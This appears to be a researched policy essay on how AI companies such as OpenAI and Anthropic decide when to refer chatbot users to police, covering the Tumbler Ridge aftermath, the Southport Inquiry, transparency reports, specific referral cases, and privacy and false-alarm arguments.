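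Solomon raised this with Altman on their video call of 4 March. In a statement afterwards, quoted in Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, he said he had asked OpenAI to "apply what they say is their new safety standards retroactively", review previously flagged cases, and promptly report to the RCMP any that it would have referred under the new standards. The words "what they say is" suggest that the minister had not yet been able to check the standards himself.

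The request is broad as worded. "Previously flagged cases" includes conversations that reviewers read and dismissed as well as those that led to a ban. Solomon gave no start date or deadline for the search.

Under Solomon's request, reviewers would also have to apply a test for imminent danger to conversations that might be a year old. Suppose a man wrote in March 2025 that he would attack his workplace the following week, and then did not. OpenAI would report him now because it would have done so at the time under the new standards, even though a reviewer might reasonably conclude that he is not dangerous today. Van Rootselaar's case is a strong argument for reporting him anyway, since she attacked some eight months after her ban. But the police would be getting old information about people who have mostly done nothing since, and they would need to know that it was old.

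Solomon said Altman had confirmed that OpenAI was already doing the review. When BetaKit asked the company, a spokesperson mentioned stronger referral criteria and "country and community context" but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

In April, OpenAI gave Global News a list of the improvements it had described to Canadian officials. The list, reprinted in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, covers responses to distress, local support, the assessment and escalation of threats, and the detection of repeat violators, but not a review of old cases.

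That is weak evidence either way. A company might do such a review and prefer not to publicize it, particularly with lawsuits coming, because each newly referred case would be one it had earlier decided not to report. The October total doesn't separate old cases from new ones, so it doesn't help. OpenAI could settle the question without identifying anyone by publishing how many cases it reviewed again and how many of those it then sent to the RCMP.

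### The other commitments of March

Apart from the review, most of what Altman agreed to on 4 March was already in the letter, as BetaKit noted. The police contact would now be with the RCMP specifically. Altman repeated the commitments to direct distressed users to local services and to improve detection of repeat violators, and on detection he also promised a full report on the systems OpenAI was developing.

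In one new commitment, quoted by Ernst, OpenAI said it would "assess how they would include" Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement when reviewing high-risk cases that involve Canadian users. OpenAI could keep this commitment without including any experts. Including them might have a considerable effect, because someone outside the company's chain of command would see real cases as they came up, which published statistics don't allow. It would also mean that more people read users' private conversations.

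In March, Solomon said he would next ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to examine OpenAI's "model". Examining the model would not have served his purpose, because tests of how ChatGPT answers violent questions don't show when OpenAI's staff call the police.

By 10 April, either the plan or the minister's description of it had changed. He said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, and he promised that "we will get accountability" (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

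If "all" is accurate, this access was the most useful thing the government obtained. Officials could read the criteria that OpenAI has kept out of its letter and public posts, and see who can overrule a reviewer. The institute would also need past cases to judge how staff apply the criteria. The public still depends on what the institute chooses to publish.

Relations with British Columbia went worse, and by September the province was suing OpenAI. One headline on the suit, in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), describes the promised reforms as "never delivered". That presents an allegation as fact. Sharma, who read the complaint, stresses in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) that no court has tested any of its claims. OpenAI said in April that it had already strengthened its safeguards. Both sides can maintain their positions fairly easily because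 the promises included no dates or measures that would show which of them is right.

### OpenAI at the Southport Inquiry

In November 2026 British lawyers put similar questions to OpenAI in a more formal setting, the Southport Inquiry. This is a public inquiry into the murder of three young girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024. Its first phase found that the authorities could and should have stopped the killer, Axel Rudakubana, who had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism programme.

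The second phase of the Southport inquiry deals with how the authorities manage people fixated on violence and how the internet influences them. The inquiry sent 69 requests for witness statements, some to companies such as X, Meta, Google and TikTok, according to Sky News' *Southport inquiry chair says young people 'must be diverted from impulses'* (2026).

OpenAI's witness was Brian Fishman, its head of strategic risks policy. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* describes his evidence, but it is a news aggregator's rewrite and may be unreliable. It wrongly dates the Tumbler Ridge shooting to January. It also says Fishman described police referrals as "safe completions", OpenAI's term for answers that help a user only as far as is safe. The writer probably merged his answer about referrals with one about what ChatGPT tells people.

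Much of the questioning seems to have been about the second subject. Richard Boyle, who questioned Fishman, took him through more than 30 cases in which attackers had allegedly used AI for practical help. The cases involved eleven models and over 70 deaths. Fishman replied that the number did not surprise him, because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. The inquiry also heard that, in tests by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, ChatGPT had refused only 48 percent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80 percent.

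Fishman's point about popularity is reasonable. A chatbot with most of the users will have most of the attackers, even if it is no more helpful to them than its rivals. But popularity doesn't explain a lower refusal rate, which doesn't depend on how many people use the product.

The list of attacks is more relevant to the escalation threshold than the refusal rate is, because it is close to a list of people whom somebody might have reported. One was a 16-year-old who carried out a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly given him a map of a school campus. HeadTopics does not report that anyone asked whether OpenAI's software had flagged him beforehand and, if so, what the reviewers decided. Answers to those questions for every case on the list that involved ChatGPT would give a rough count of missed referrals.

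Fishman said of Tumbler Ridge, as the ministers had been told in February, that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning that met its threshold. He added that the referral process had improved since the attack and that he expected it to improve further. Solomon had heard much the same nine months earlier and had asked for a plan.

Fishman did say something new about who decides. According to a paraphrase by the aggregator HeadTopics, "legal team experts" make the judgement calls. If this is right, it fills the largest gap in O'Leary's letter. It would also mean that the more reluctant group now decides, since the Journal reported that OpenAI's lawyers had argued for fewer referrals while investigators wanted more. But the paraphrase is weak evidence, and the phrase could easily be a garbled version of something like "the legal team and experts", which would describe a panel.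 Under either reading, we don't know whether an executive can overrule the decision.

HeadTopics also says the 200 or more referrals were about credible and imminent attack planning, but Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's post doesn't limit them this way. If the total covers only planned attacks, OpenAI must have made more referrals overall. More likely, the HeadTopics writer applied OpenAI's stated standard for referrals to the total. HeadTopics gives no number for referrals to British police and doesn't say how long a referral takes, but it is a short rewrite and may have left those answers out.

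The inquiry put similar questions to Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, who said the authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). Nicholas Moss, a lawyer for the inquiry, asked whether he was seriously suggesting that the police would not want the information. Rawle stood by his answer and added that nobody had asked YouTube to report everything.

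He was surely right about the volume. His answer is a good argument against reporting every removal, but it doesn't settle which removals are serious enough to report. YouTube has to decide that, just as OpenAI does. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and makes a few hundred referrals a quarter, which suggests that a company can pick a small number of cases from an enormous amount of material, though not necessarily the right ones.

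Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told the inquiry about users whom none of this reaches. They use open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. A user can remove the safety training and ask the model about an attack as often as he likes. No company sees the conversation, so no company can flag it or be summoned by a minister to explain it.

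## What companies publish of their own accord

Ministers and inquiries can question a company directly, but everyone else depends on what it chooses to publish, mostly privacy policies, transparency reports and occasional posts. OpenAI has published its test for when to call the police and one figure for how often it does so. Anthropic has said in broad terms that it may report users, and police records show that it does, but it has not published a figure for how often.

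### Permissions and thresholds

OpenAI says it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, whereas its competitors tend to describe what they are allowed to do. Anthropic's privacy policy, in effect from 10 September 2026, allows it to disclose data to law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. The version that took effect in July had further grounds for disclosure, including addressing fraud or other illegal activity and enforcing Anthropic's own terms, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

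This permission is too broad to serve as an escalation threshold. It would cover a user who threatened to burn down an empty barn, and perhaps one who asked how to grow cannabis where growing it is a crime. Anthropic presumably doesn't report everyone it could, so users can't learn from the policy whom it normally reports.

Anthropic's page about government requests uses narrower language than its privacy policy. It says the company requires valid legal process except in an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death". This exception applies when authorities ask Anthropic for data, so the privacy policy is a better guide to when the company may approach the police itself. Some coverage of Anthropic's referrals nevertheless quotes the exception as the rule the company applied.

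Meta's clause also permits disclosure without requiring it. Meta may share information with law enforcement if it believes this is reasonably necessary to protect people or prevent death, among other purposes, according to the clause as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a page from an automated tracker of company policies. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, may refer "serious cases" to the police but does not define the term, according to ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*.

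| Company | Stated standard | Who decides | Published count of referrals | What users learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff review cases, with experts for difficult ones; who has the final say is unclear | "Over 200" for July to September 2026 | A general warning in its posts |
| Anthropic | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property | A human review team, according to a Florida arrest report | None in its transparency hub | A general warning in its privacy policy; its promise of individual notice covers government requests |
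| Meta | Belief that sharing is reasonably necessary to protect people or prevent death, among other grounds | Unclear | Unclear | A general warning in its policy |
| Character.AI | "Serious cases", undefined | The company, at its own discretion | Unclear | A general warning in its guidelines, with no notice or appeal procedure described |

The table leaves out Google, Microsoft and xAI because there is too little evidence about their chatbots to compare them fairly. Google's witness at the Southport Inquiry spoke about YouTube and didn't give a standard for conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot. ConductAtlas quotes a "Gemini" policy on giving data to law enforcement, but the policy may belong to a different company of that name, and it covers requests from law enforcement rather than referrals by the company.

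Contractors for Microsoft have reviewed prompts and photos from the image editor in Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and some of the material was disturbing or possibly illegal. Business Today reports that their job was to judge whether the AI's output was accurate, not to flag dangerous users. People at a company can therefore read a worrying message without being part of any process for reporting it. The referrals in the news in late 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so there are no comparable cases that show how xAI, the maker of Grok, decides whether to report a user.

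Anthropic's policies don't identify who decides whether to report a user. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticizes them for leaving out who makes the report, how quickly, what threshold applies, and what happens to conversations that don't meet it. He objects that nobody outside the company can see how it reached its decisions, but he doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet in the cases he discusses.

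Users get little individual warning. Anthropic promises to tell people when a government requests their data, except in emergencies or when children are at risk. It has a good reason not to promise the same for every referral, since a warning could lead a dangerous person to hide a weapon or act sooner. That reason is weaker once the police have visited the user or dropped the case. A company could then tell the user about the referral and let them correct its account of what they meant.

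### What the transparency reports count

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures about their dealings with the authorities, mainly counts of government requests for data. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests. A non-content request is for details such as a user's name or email address, while a content request is for the conversations themselves. In an emergency request, an authority asks for data quickly because somebody may be in danger.

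The 28 emergency requests came from authorities who had spotted an emergency and approached OpenAI. They are not a count of dangerous users whom OpenAI had spotted. A referral of Van Rootselaar in June 2025 would not have been counted in any of these categories.

A referral can still affect the figures later. Police who receive a few alarming messages from OpenAI may return with a warrant for the rest of the account, which OpenAI would count as a content request. Some of the 146 requests may have started this way. OpenAI doesn't separate them out, so adding requests to referrals could count the same user twice.

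Requests have risen quickly. OpenAI recorded 224 non-content, 75 content and 10 emergency requests in its report for the second half of 2025, and the total for the next six months was more than two and a half times as high. This isn't evidence that OpenAI became more willing to call the police, since it could mean only that more investigators thought to ask for chatbot records.

The 2025 report also shows that OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the 10 emergency requests. The police may have asked about people with no account, or the requests may have failed OpenAI's legal test, so the low figure for emergencies does not necessarily show reluctance to help. OpenAI has published no comparable table of results for its referrals.

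Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. Between July and December 2025, it received two content requests, 20 non-content requests and no emergency requests. Agencies also sent it seven preservation requests, asking it to keep data while they sought legal authority to obtain it. The emergency count, again, leaves out any users whom Anthropic reported on its own initiative.

The largest figures concern child abuse. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child abuse material. US law requires these reports, so they don't show how OpenAI uses its discretion over violent users. The total also doesn't show how many people OpenAI reported, because the company says it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, and it counts supplemental reports too.

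Anthropic gives more detail about its child-protection reports than about any referral for violence. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026. Most came from hash matching, and about 2,000 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images. A further 193 belong to a group that includes grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor. Anthropic can evidently count cases in which it thought a person was in danger and told an outside body, but the page gives no such count for users who threaten to shoot adults.

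Anthropic also reports banning 11.4 million accounts in those six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company overturned 42,000, or a little over a tenth of those appealed. That share isn't an error rate for all bans, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. People reported to the police have no published appeal route of this kind, and the company has released no count of mistaken referrals.

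### Anthropic's referrals

In the second half of 2026, journalists and police revealed three cases in which Anthropic had reported someone. Police records, court records or police statements to established news outlets support each case.

The first began on Friday 14 August. A man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report, which shows that Anthropic contacted the city's police at nine the following Tuesday morning, as Brinsa recounts. The company confirmed to the Standard that it had banned the account and referred the case. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September.

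Six weeks later, a woman in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next night she mentioned a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its human reviewers decided to report them. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary. Tom's Hardware checked the court records and found a felony charge dated 30 September, under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings and terrorism. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* dates the charge to October, but the court records are better evidence.

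The most recent case was in Namyangju, a city near Seoul. On 24 November a man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to send explosives as cargo. Anthropic gave his messages and user information to the FBI, which passed them to South Korea's National Police Agency, and officers searched his home on 2 December. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026) reports that the officers found no explosives and decided at the scene that he posed no danger. Police had not formally booked him but were still considering whether he could be charged over a threat typed to a chatbot.

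A fourth case may belong with these. Police in San Antonio, Texas, arrested a 22-year-old man after the FBI warned them about messages in "an Anthropic AI chat" that mentioned shooting at a nearby elementary school. Tom's Hardware doesn't report who alerted the FBI. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but a relative or someone else who saw the messages could also have reported them.

These cases are weak evidence of when Anthropic would report an ordinary threat. In San Francisco and South Korea the user threatened the company or its chief executive, and any business might call the police about that, whatever its policy on private conversations. In Florida the target was the police force. None of the three resembles a teenager describing gun violence over several days without naming a victim. The San Antonio case would be more informative, but only if Anthropic made the report.

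They also can't be used to count referrals. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) relays a September report by The American Prospect that Anthropic's security team routinely reports threats to police departments around the country. It quotes the company as tracking "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". If this is accurate, there are probably many more referrals than the three that became news, and some may be based on months of a user's behaviour rather than a single message.

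The public hears about a referral when police make an arrest, search a home or release a report, or when the target is well known. If officers decide not to act on a warning, usually only they and the company know about it. The known cases therefore probably include too many dramatic threats and too few ambiguous ones, which would show more about the threshold for reporting a user.

The cases give some idea of how quickly threats are handled. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic took four days, including a weekend, to report a man who claimed to have a rifle and a particular target. The published accounts don't show when the software flagged him or when somebody first read the messages. In the Korean case, IBTimes UK cites reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI "immediately", but the search came eight days after the threat. Passing the case between countries and tracing the man through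 his internet address probably took much of that time. Without times for each step, outsiders can't tell whether a slow response is the company's fault.

### More than 200 referrals in one quarter

In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI reported "over 200 law enforcement referrals" for July to September and promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported 15 to 30 referrals a year for the period before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

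Fifteen to thirty a year is 3.75 to 7.5 a quarter, so the new quarterly rate is at least 27 to 53 times the old one. An increase that large is unlikely to come from rounding or a few unusual cases, and it fits with the looser criteria that OpenAI described to Canadian ministers. But the multiple is uncertain because the old and new figures come from different sources and may count different things.

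The older figure is apparently an estimate by the Journal's unnamed sources. They were describing a dispute over violent users, so it may cover only those users. Rijo takes the new total to be about possible violence too, which is the natural reading because the post is about violence prevention. But OpenAI's sentence refers only to law enforcement referrals, so the total might also include threats of self-harm, fraud or other crimes. It can't include the company's child abuse reports, because there are tens of thousands of those a quarter.

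OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as one referral. A user with three accounts might count as one referral or three, and a case sent to both the FBI and a local police force might count as one or two. If staff used to count people and now count reports, the total would rise even if OpenAI referred no more people than before. This probably doesn't explain most of the increase, but it could greatly change how many times larger the total appears.

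The quarter may also have been unusual. If staff sent the police a batch of old cases during the summer, after the review Solomon had requested, later quarters would have fewer referrals.

OpenAI writes that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that its evidence was links to two news reports. One was about the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so his arrest must have come around 20 June. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so the case can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

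The other link led to a Florida television report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which may be Zhou's. If so, OpenAI probably made that referral before July as well, since he wrote his messages in March and pleaded guilty in August. Both cases may be good examples of why a company should call the police, though the farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty. Neither shows what happened after the referrals OpenAI was announcing.

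### A promise to publish more

OpenAI plans to issue the Community Safety Report every six months. It has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and to include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data". It has also promised "meaningful findings", and will decide which findings are meaningful. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or error rates for the system that estimates users' ages.

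Its choice of measure matters because a rising number of referrals doesn't by itself show whether OpenAI is finding more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones. Suppose it made 200 referrals in one quarter and 400 in the next. If the police found a serious threat in 40 cases both times, all the extra referrals were false alarms. If they found 40 and then 80, OpenAI had found twice as many threats with the same proportion of false alarms.

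The first report will also lack a clean baseline. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards announced in October were due to begin rolling out within a few weeks, which is partway through the period the report will cover. Ending chats automatically could reduce referrals by stopping some users before they say anything specific enough to report, or increase them if staff treat an ended chat as a new warning sign. Monthly figures would help readers separate the periods before and after the rollout began, while a single six-month total would mix them.

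Nobody outside OpenAI can recount its 200 referrals, though an auditor could compare the total with internal records if the company allowed it. Police could also provide a check, because they receive every referral. The FBI or the RCMP could publish how many warnings it gets from each AI company and how many lead to a visit, an arrest or no action. These figures would also cover companies that publish nothing, but they would miss people whom a company decided not to report. Only the company's own records cover those people.

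A company can also revise its voluntary rules and reports without anyone's approval. Anthropic put two versions of its privacy policy into effect within about two months, in July and September, and OpenAI has reworded its referral test. The edits may be sensible, but they make it harder to hold either company to an earlier standard. Rijo noticed that OpenAI used two names for its new report in the same post and gave no month for the first edition. If OpenAI later drops a figure that has become embarrassing, readers may not be able to tell whether it changed its method or stopped publishing bad news.

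The anonymized examples could be the most useful part of the new report, depending on which ones OpenAI picks. A man who names his victim, buys a gun and gives a date would meet almost any standard, so readers would learn little from his case about where the threshold is. They would learn more from two similar cases in which staff called the police about one user but not the other, if OpenAI explained why. The cases of the Tennessee and Texas students would suit this comparison.

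## Privacy, false alarms and the case against reporting more

OpenAI gave its figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter partly to answer critics who thought it called the police too rarely. Other critics fear that AI companies will be too quick to report users. They point out that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, that a company can find dangerous users only by monitoring harmless ones too, and that a police visit can hurt someone who was never going to attack anyone.

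### What people tell a chatbot

People ask chatbots about their health, relationships and money, and many see this as something like writing in a diary or confiding in a friend, Osman (2026) wrote in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*. The Florida woman who used Claude that way now faces a second-degree felony charge, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

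A chatbot company can hold more intimate material than a search engine does. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, made this point on a call summarised in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026). He added that AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, may have access to their email, workplace messages, browsing history and passwords. He was discussing what governments could demand from AI companies, but a company looking for dangerous users may hold the same material.

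People also use chatbots to work out their own views. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, describes AI as a tool for "private exploration", in which people test ideas and explore doubts. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may want to write them down because he doesn't intend to act on them.

A user who confides in a chatbot may stop if he expects a visit from the police. A researcher who works on how AI should respond to vulnerable people argues in The Tyee (2026) that users disclose distress because the exchange feels private and free of judgment, and that referrals under secret criteria could silence the people who most need help. The researcher adds that nobody has studied this effect or raised it in the public negotiations after Tumbler Ridge. If the effect is large, more reporting could make people less safe, because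 a chatbot can't talk down a user who hides his anger from it, and a reviewer can't notice him.

The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. Huxiu compares the Zhou case with *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California case that led many American states to require therapists to protect or warn people their patients threaten. Using the different dates at which states adopted such rules, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have avoided treatment or kept quiet during it, and therapists may have turned dangerous patients away.

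This is one study, and states that imposed the duty may have differed from the others in ways Edwards couldn't measure. Therapists also treat their patients, while it's much less clear that talking to ChatGPT makes an angry person safer. Still, his result is a good reason not to assume that a duty to report can only reduce violence.

### Monitoring everyone to find a few

A company can't know which conversations are dangerous without checking the harmless ones too. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, based much of his case on this in March 2026, when Canadian politicians were considering whether to extend the Online Harms Act to chatbots. The bill had died in Parliament the year before, but the government was expected to revive it.

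Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, argued that the bill was designed for social media, where a harmful post can reach a huge audience. It exempted private messages and, apart from a narrow exception for material that sexually victimizes children, did not require companies to search for harmful content. Usually only the user and the company can see a chatbot prompt, so Geist thinks prompts belong with private messages. Requiring companies to look for dangerous users would extend monitoring to the kind of private communication the bill deliberately exempted.

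The government had added those exemptions after its 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and mandatory reports to the police within tight deadlines went badly. Critics said companies would report too much, because those that feared a penalty for missing something would have an incentive to send the police doubtful cases. Geist expected the same incentive to arise with chatbots.

He also doubts that such a duty would stop at chatbots. If a company must report what someone types into ChatGPT, he finds it hard to see why companies shouldn't also have to report the same words in a search query, text message or email. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist makes the same point about articles people store in the cloud. Technology companies handle almost everything people write, so the duty could reach almost all of it.

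Unlike an email service, though, which carries messages between people, OpenAI's own product replies to the user. ChatGPT reportedly advised the Texas teenager on where to enter his school. That gives OpenAI a responsibility for the conversation that an email provider doesn't have, although the conversation is just as private to the person typing.

Geist would accept some regulation of chatbots' answers, which he treats as separate from monitoring what users say. A company can train a model to refuse to help plan a shooting without any employee reading the request. This protects privacy well, but it doesn't alert anyone to the person who asked.

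Monitoring also gives companies a reason to keep conversations longer. OpenAI wants to catch patterns that emerge over weeks, and it can't do that with messages it has deleted. Participants in the discussion that Abdalla summarises recognised that keeping data for safety conflicts with keeping as little as possible for privacy. She also describes "reverse searches", in which investigators start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. Records that a company keeps to find a future attacker would also be available for these searches.

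Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that after an event like Tumbler Ridge, safety always gains at the expense of privacy, and that governments with the power to demand personal information will always find a reason to use it. JCCF similarly fears that regulation would let Ottawa influence how Canadians use AI. Both worry more about state power than about a company's own decision to call the police, but the state would gain some power over that decision if ministers wrote the criteria for it.

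Osman cites a survey for the federal privacy commissioner in which 89 percent of Canadians were at least somewhat concerned about their privacy. Only 40 percent thought businesses respected their privacy rights, compared with 62 percent who thought the government did. In a separate Leger poll, 83 percent worried about privacy and AI. None of these figures measures how people would weigh privacy against the chance of preventing a shooting. Respondents' greater trust in the government on privacy also slightly weakens the case for leaving reporting decisions to companies.

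### When the police arrive

OpenAI holds back partly because "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. At the Ottawa meeting in February, OpenAI discussed with ministers how it handles referrals that may involve young people. BetaKit also reports a concern that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what they would receive, including messages from people with mental health problems.

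The company has an interest in arguing against more referrals, since they take staff time and users who fear them may leave. Even so, "distress" may be too mild a word for what a police visit can cause. Officers who expect an armed man can frighten or injure someone who was only writing fiction, and a teenager in a mental health crisis may react in a way that makes things worse.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what happened to the people it reported by mistake, so the best evidence comes from companies' reports of child abuse images. Kashmir Hill investigated two mistaken reports for The New York Times in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (2022). Two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, had photographed their sons' medical problems. Google's software flagged the pictures, and police investigated both men and cleared them.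 Google still refused to restore their accounts, and the San Francisco father lost his email, phone number and years of family photographs.

Two cases can't show how common this is, but police figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022 give some idea. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from the American clearinghouse NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed 852 as child abuse material and found that 471, about one in nine referrals, were not. The police still kept personal data from those mistaken reports. Companies may well make more mistakes with threats of violence, because judging a threat requires guessing what someone will do, whereas an officer can compare a picture with a legal definition.

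Much can depend on that guess, as in the case of the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported. According to vb.kg's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, which relays the BBC, his messages mentioned killing his son by 20 June, hiring a hitman, and attacking schools, churches or police officers so that the police would shoot him. Investigators found that he had looked up poisons, including ricin, and tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. They seized bottles of unknown substances and a noose from his home.

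His lawyer says he was typing nonsense and took no practical steps. When he was released, investigators were still examining his phone and the seized items for signs that he had begun to prepare a crime. It would be wrong to call this a false alarm, and few people would want a company to stay silent about those messages. But if the lawyer is right, he was held for nearly two months over things he wrote to a chatbot. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stressed that courts need the full context of such conversations.

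### The case for more reporting

Taylor Owen, who advises the government on online safety, accepts that the privacy concerns are legitimate but points out that companies already monitor conversations. "We just don't know how and by whom", he told Osman. This is a strong reply to the part of Geist's argument about monitoring. OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar and its employees had read her messages before anyone had to decide whether to call the police, so a referral would not have required any more scanning.

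A report would have shown the police her messages, which only a few employees had seen, and that is a further and more serious loss of privacy. So Owen's point doesn't show that companies should report more people, but it does mean that not reporting someone protects much less of their privacy than it may seem to.

On the day of the Ottawa meeting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to bring chatbots under the new law immediately. Helen Hayes, Owen's colleague at McGill University, objected to the discretion companies have, saying that "internal flagging without a clear, legally defined escalation path is insufficient" (quoted in Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI*). CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, blames Parliament for never establishing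 what companies must do when their systems detect dangerous behaviour.

A defined reporting path doesn't necessarily lead to more reports. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, sits on the same advisory panel as Owen. She said in rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026) that she couldn't see how a new bill could leave chatbots out. But she warned Osman that a badly set threshold could expose intimate conversations "at the slightest suspicion" of a crime, and that the government would have to define it very narrowly. The government has since introduced a bill with a separate framework for chatbots, according to the pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*.

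Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament, proposed that a judge should decide when authorities may see personal information. That would work well for a government data request, but it's harder to apply to a referral, because nobody outside the company knows there is anything for a judge to consider until the company reports it.

People who receive threats have a claim to protection too. Zhou's former girlfriend had blocked him, but he kept reaching her from temporary phone numbers. Only OpenAI could have warned anyone about what he was telling ChatGPT. The court gave her a good deal of protection without sending him to prison. Besides his probation, it ordered him to wear an ankle monitor for two years, stay away from her, give up guns and take a psychological course, according to Huxiu.

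IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes another case, a lawsuit in which a San Francisco woman alleges that OpenAI failed her. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI's software flagged her former partner's account over "mass casualty weapons", and the company suspended the account but restored it after a human review. She complained to OpenAI in November 2025. The company called the situation "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up. Police arrested the man in January on charges that included bomb threats.

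No court has tested her account. If it is accurate, OpenAI could have investigated without monitoring anyone new, because the woman had brought it the evidence herself. Improving how companies respond to complaints like hers would barely reduce other users' privacy and should appeal to both sides of the debate.

### How often attackers reveal their plans

People who favour more reporting can also point to research showing that many attackers tell someone beforehand, which threat specialists call "leakage". *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 school attacks by 41 attackers between 1974 and 2000, using investigative, school and court records and interviews with ten of the attackers. It found that in 81 percent of the attacks, at least one other person, usually another young person, had known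 of the attacker's idea or plan.

The FBI later used law-enforcement files to study 63 active shooters of all ages. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) found that 56 percent had revealed to a third party that they intended to commit violence. The share was 88 percent among those aged 17 or under, though this group was very small, and 51 percent among adults. People who noticed worrying behaviour often spoke to the shooter or did nothing. Someone told the police in 41 percent of cases.

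These studies make it plausible that some future attackers, particularly young ones, will tell a chatbot about their plans. Someone who keeps a plan from his friends may find ChatGPT easier to talk to, and a company wouldn't ignore the warning out of loyalty or embarrassment, as a classmate might. But the researchers looked for warnings from people who had already attacked, and didn't count the people who said similar things and never hurt anyone. A reviewer starts with the messages, and so needs to know how many of the people who send them are harmless.

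### An invented example with 1.2 billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The company's software flags 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the software is probably more accurate than any real system.

The software flags 99 planners, but it also flags 0.01 percent of the 1.2 billion harmless users, or about 120,000 people. Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged users is planning anything, so the company can't simply forward its flags to the police.

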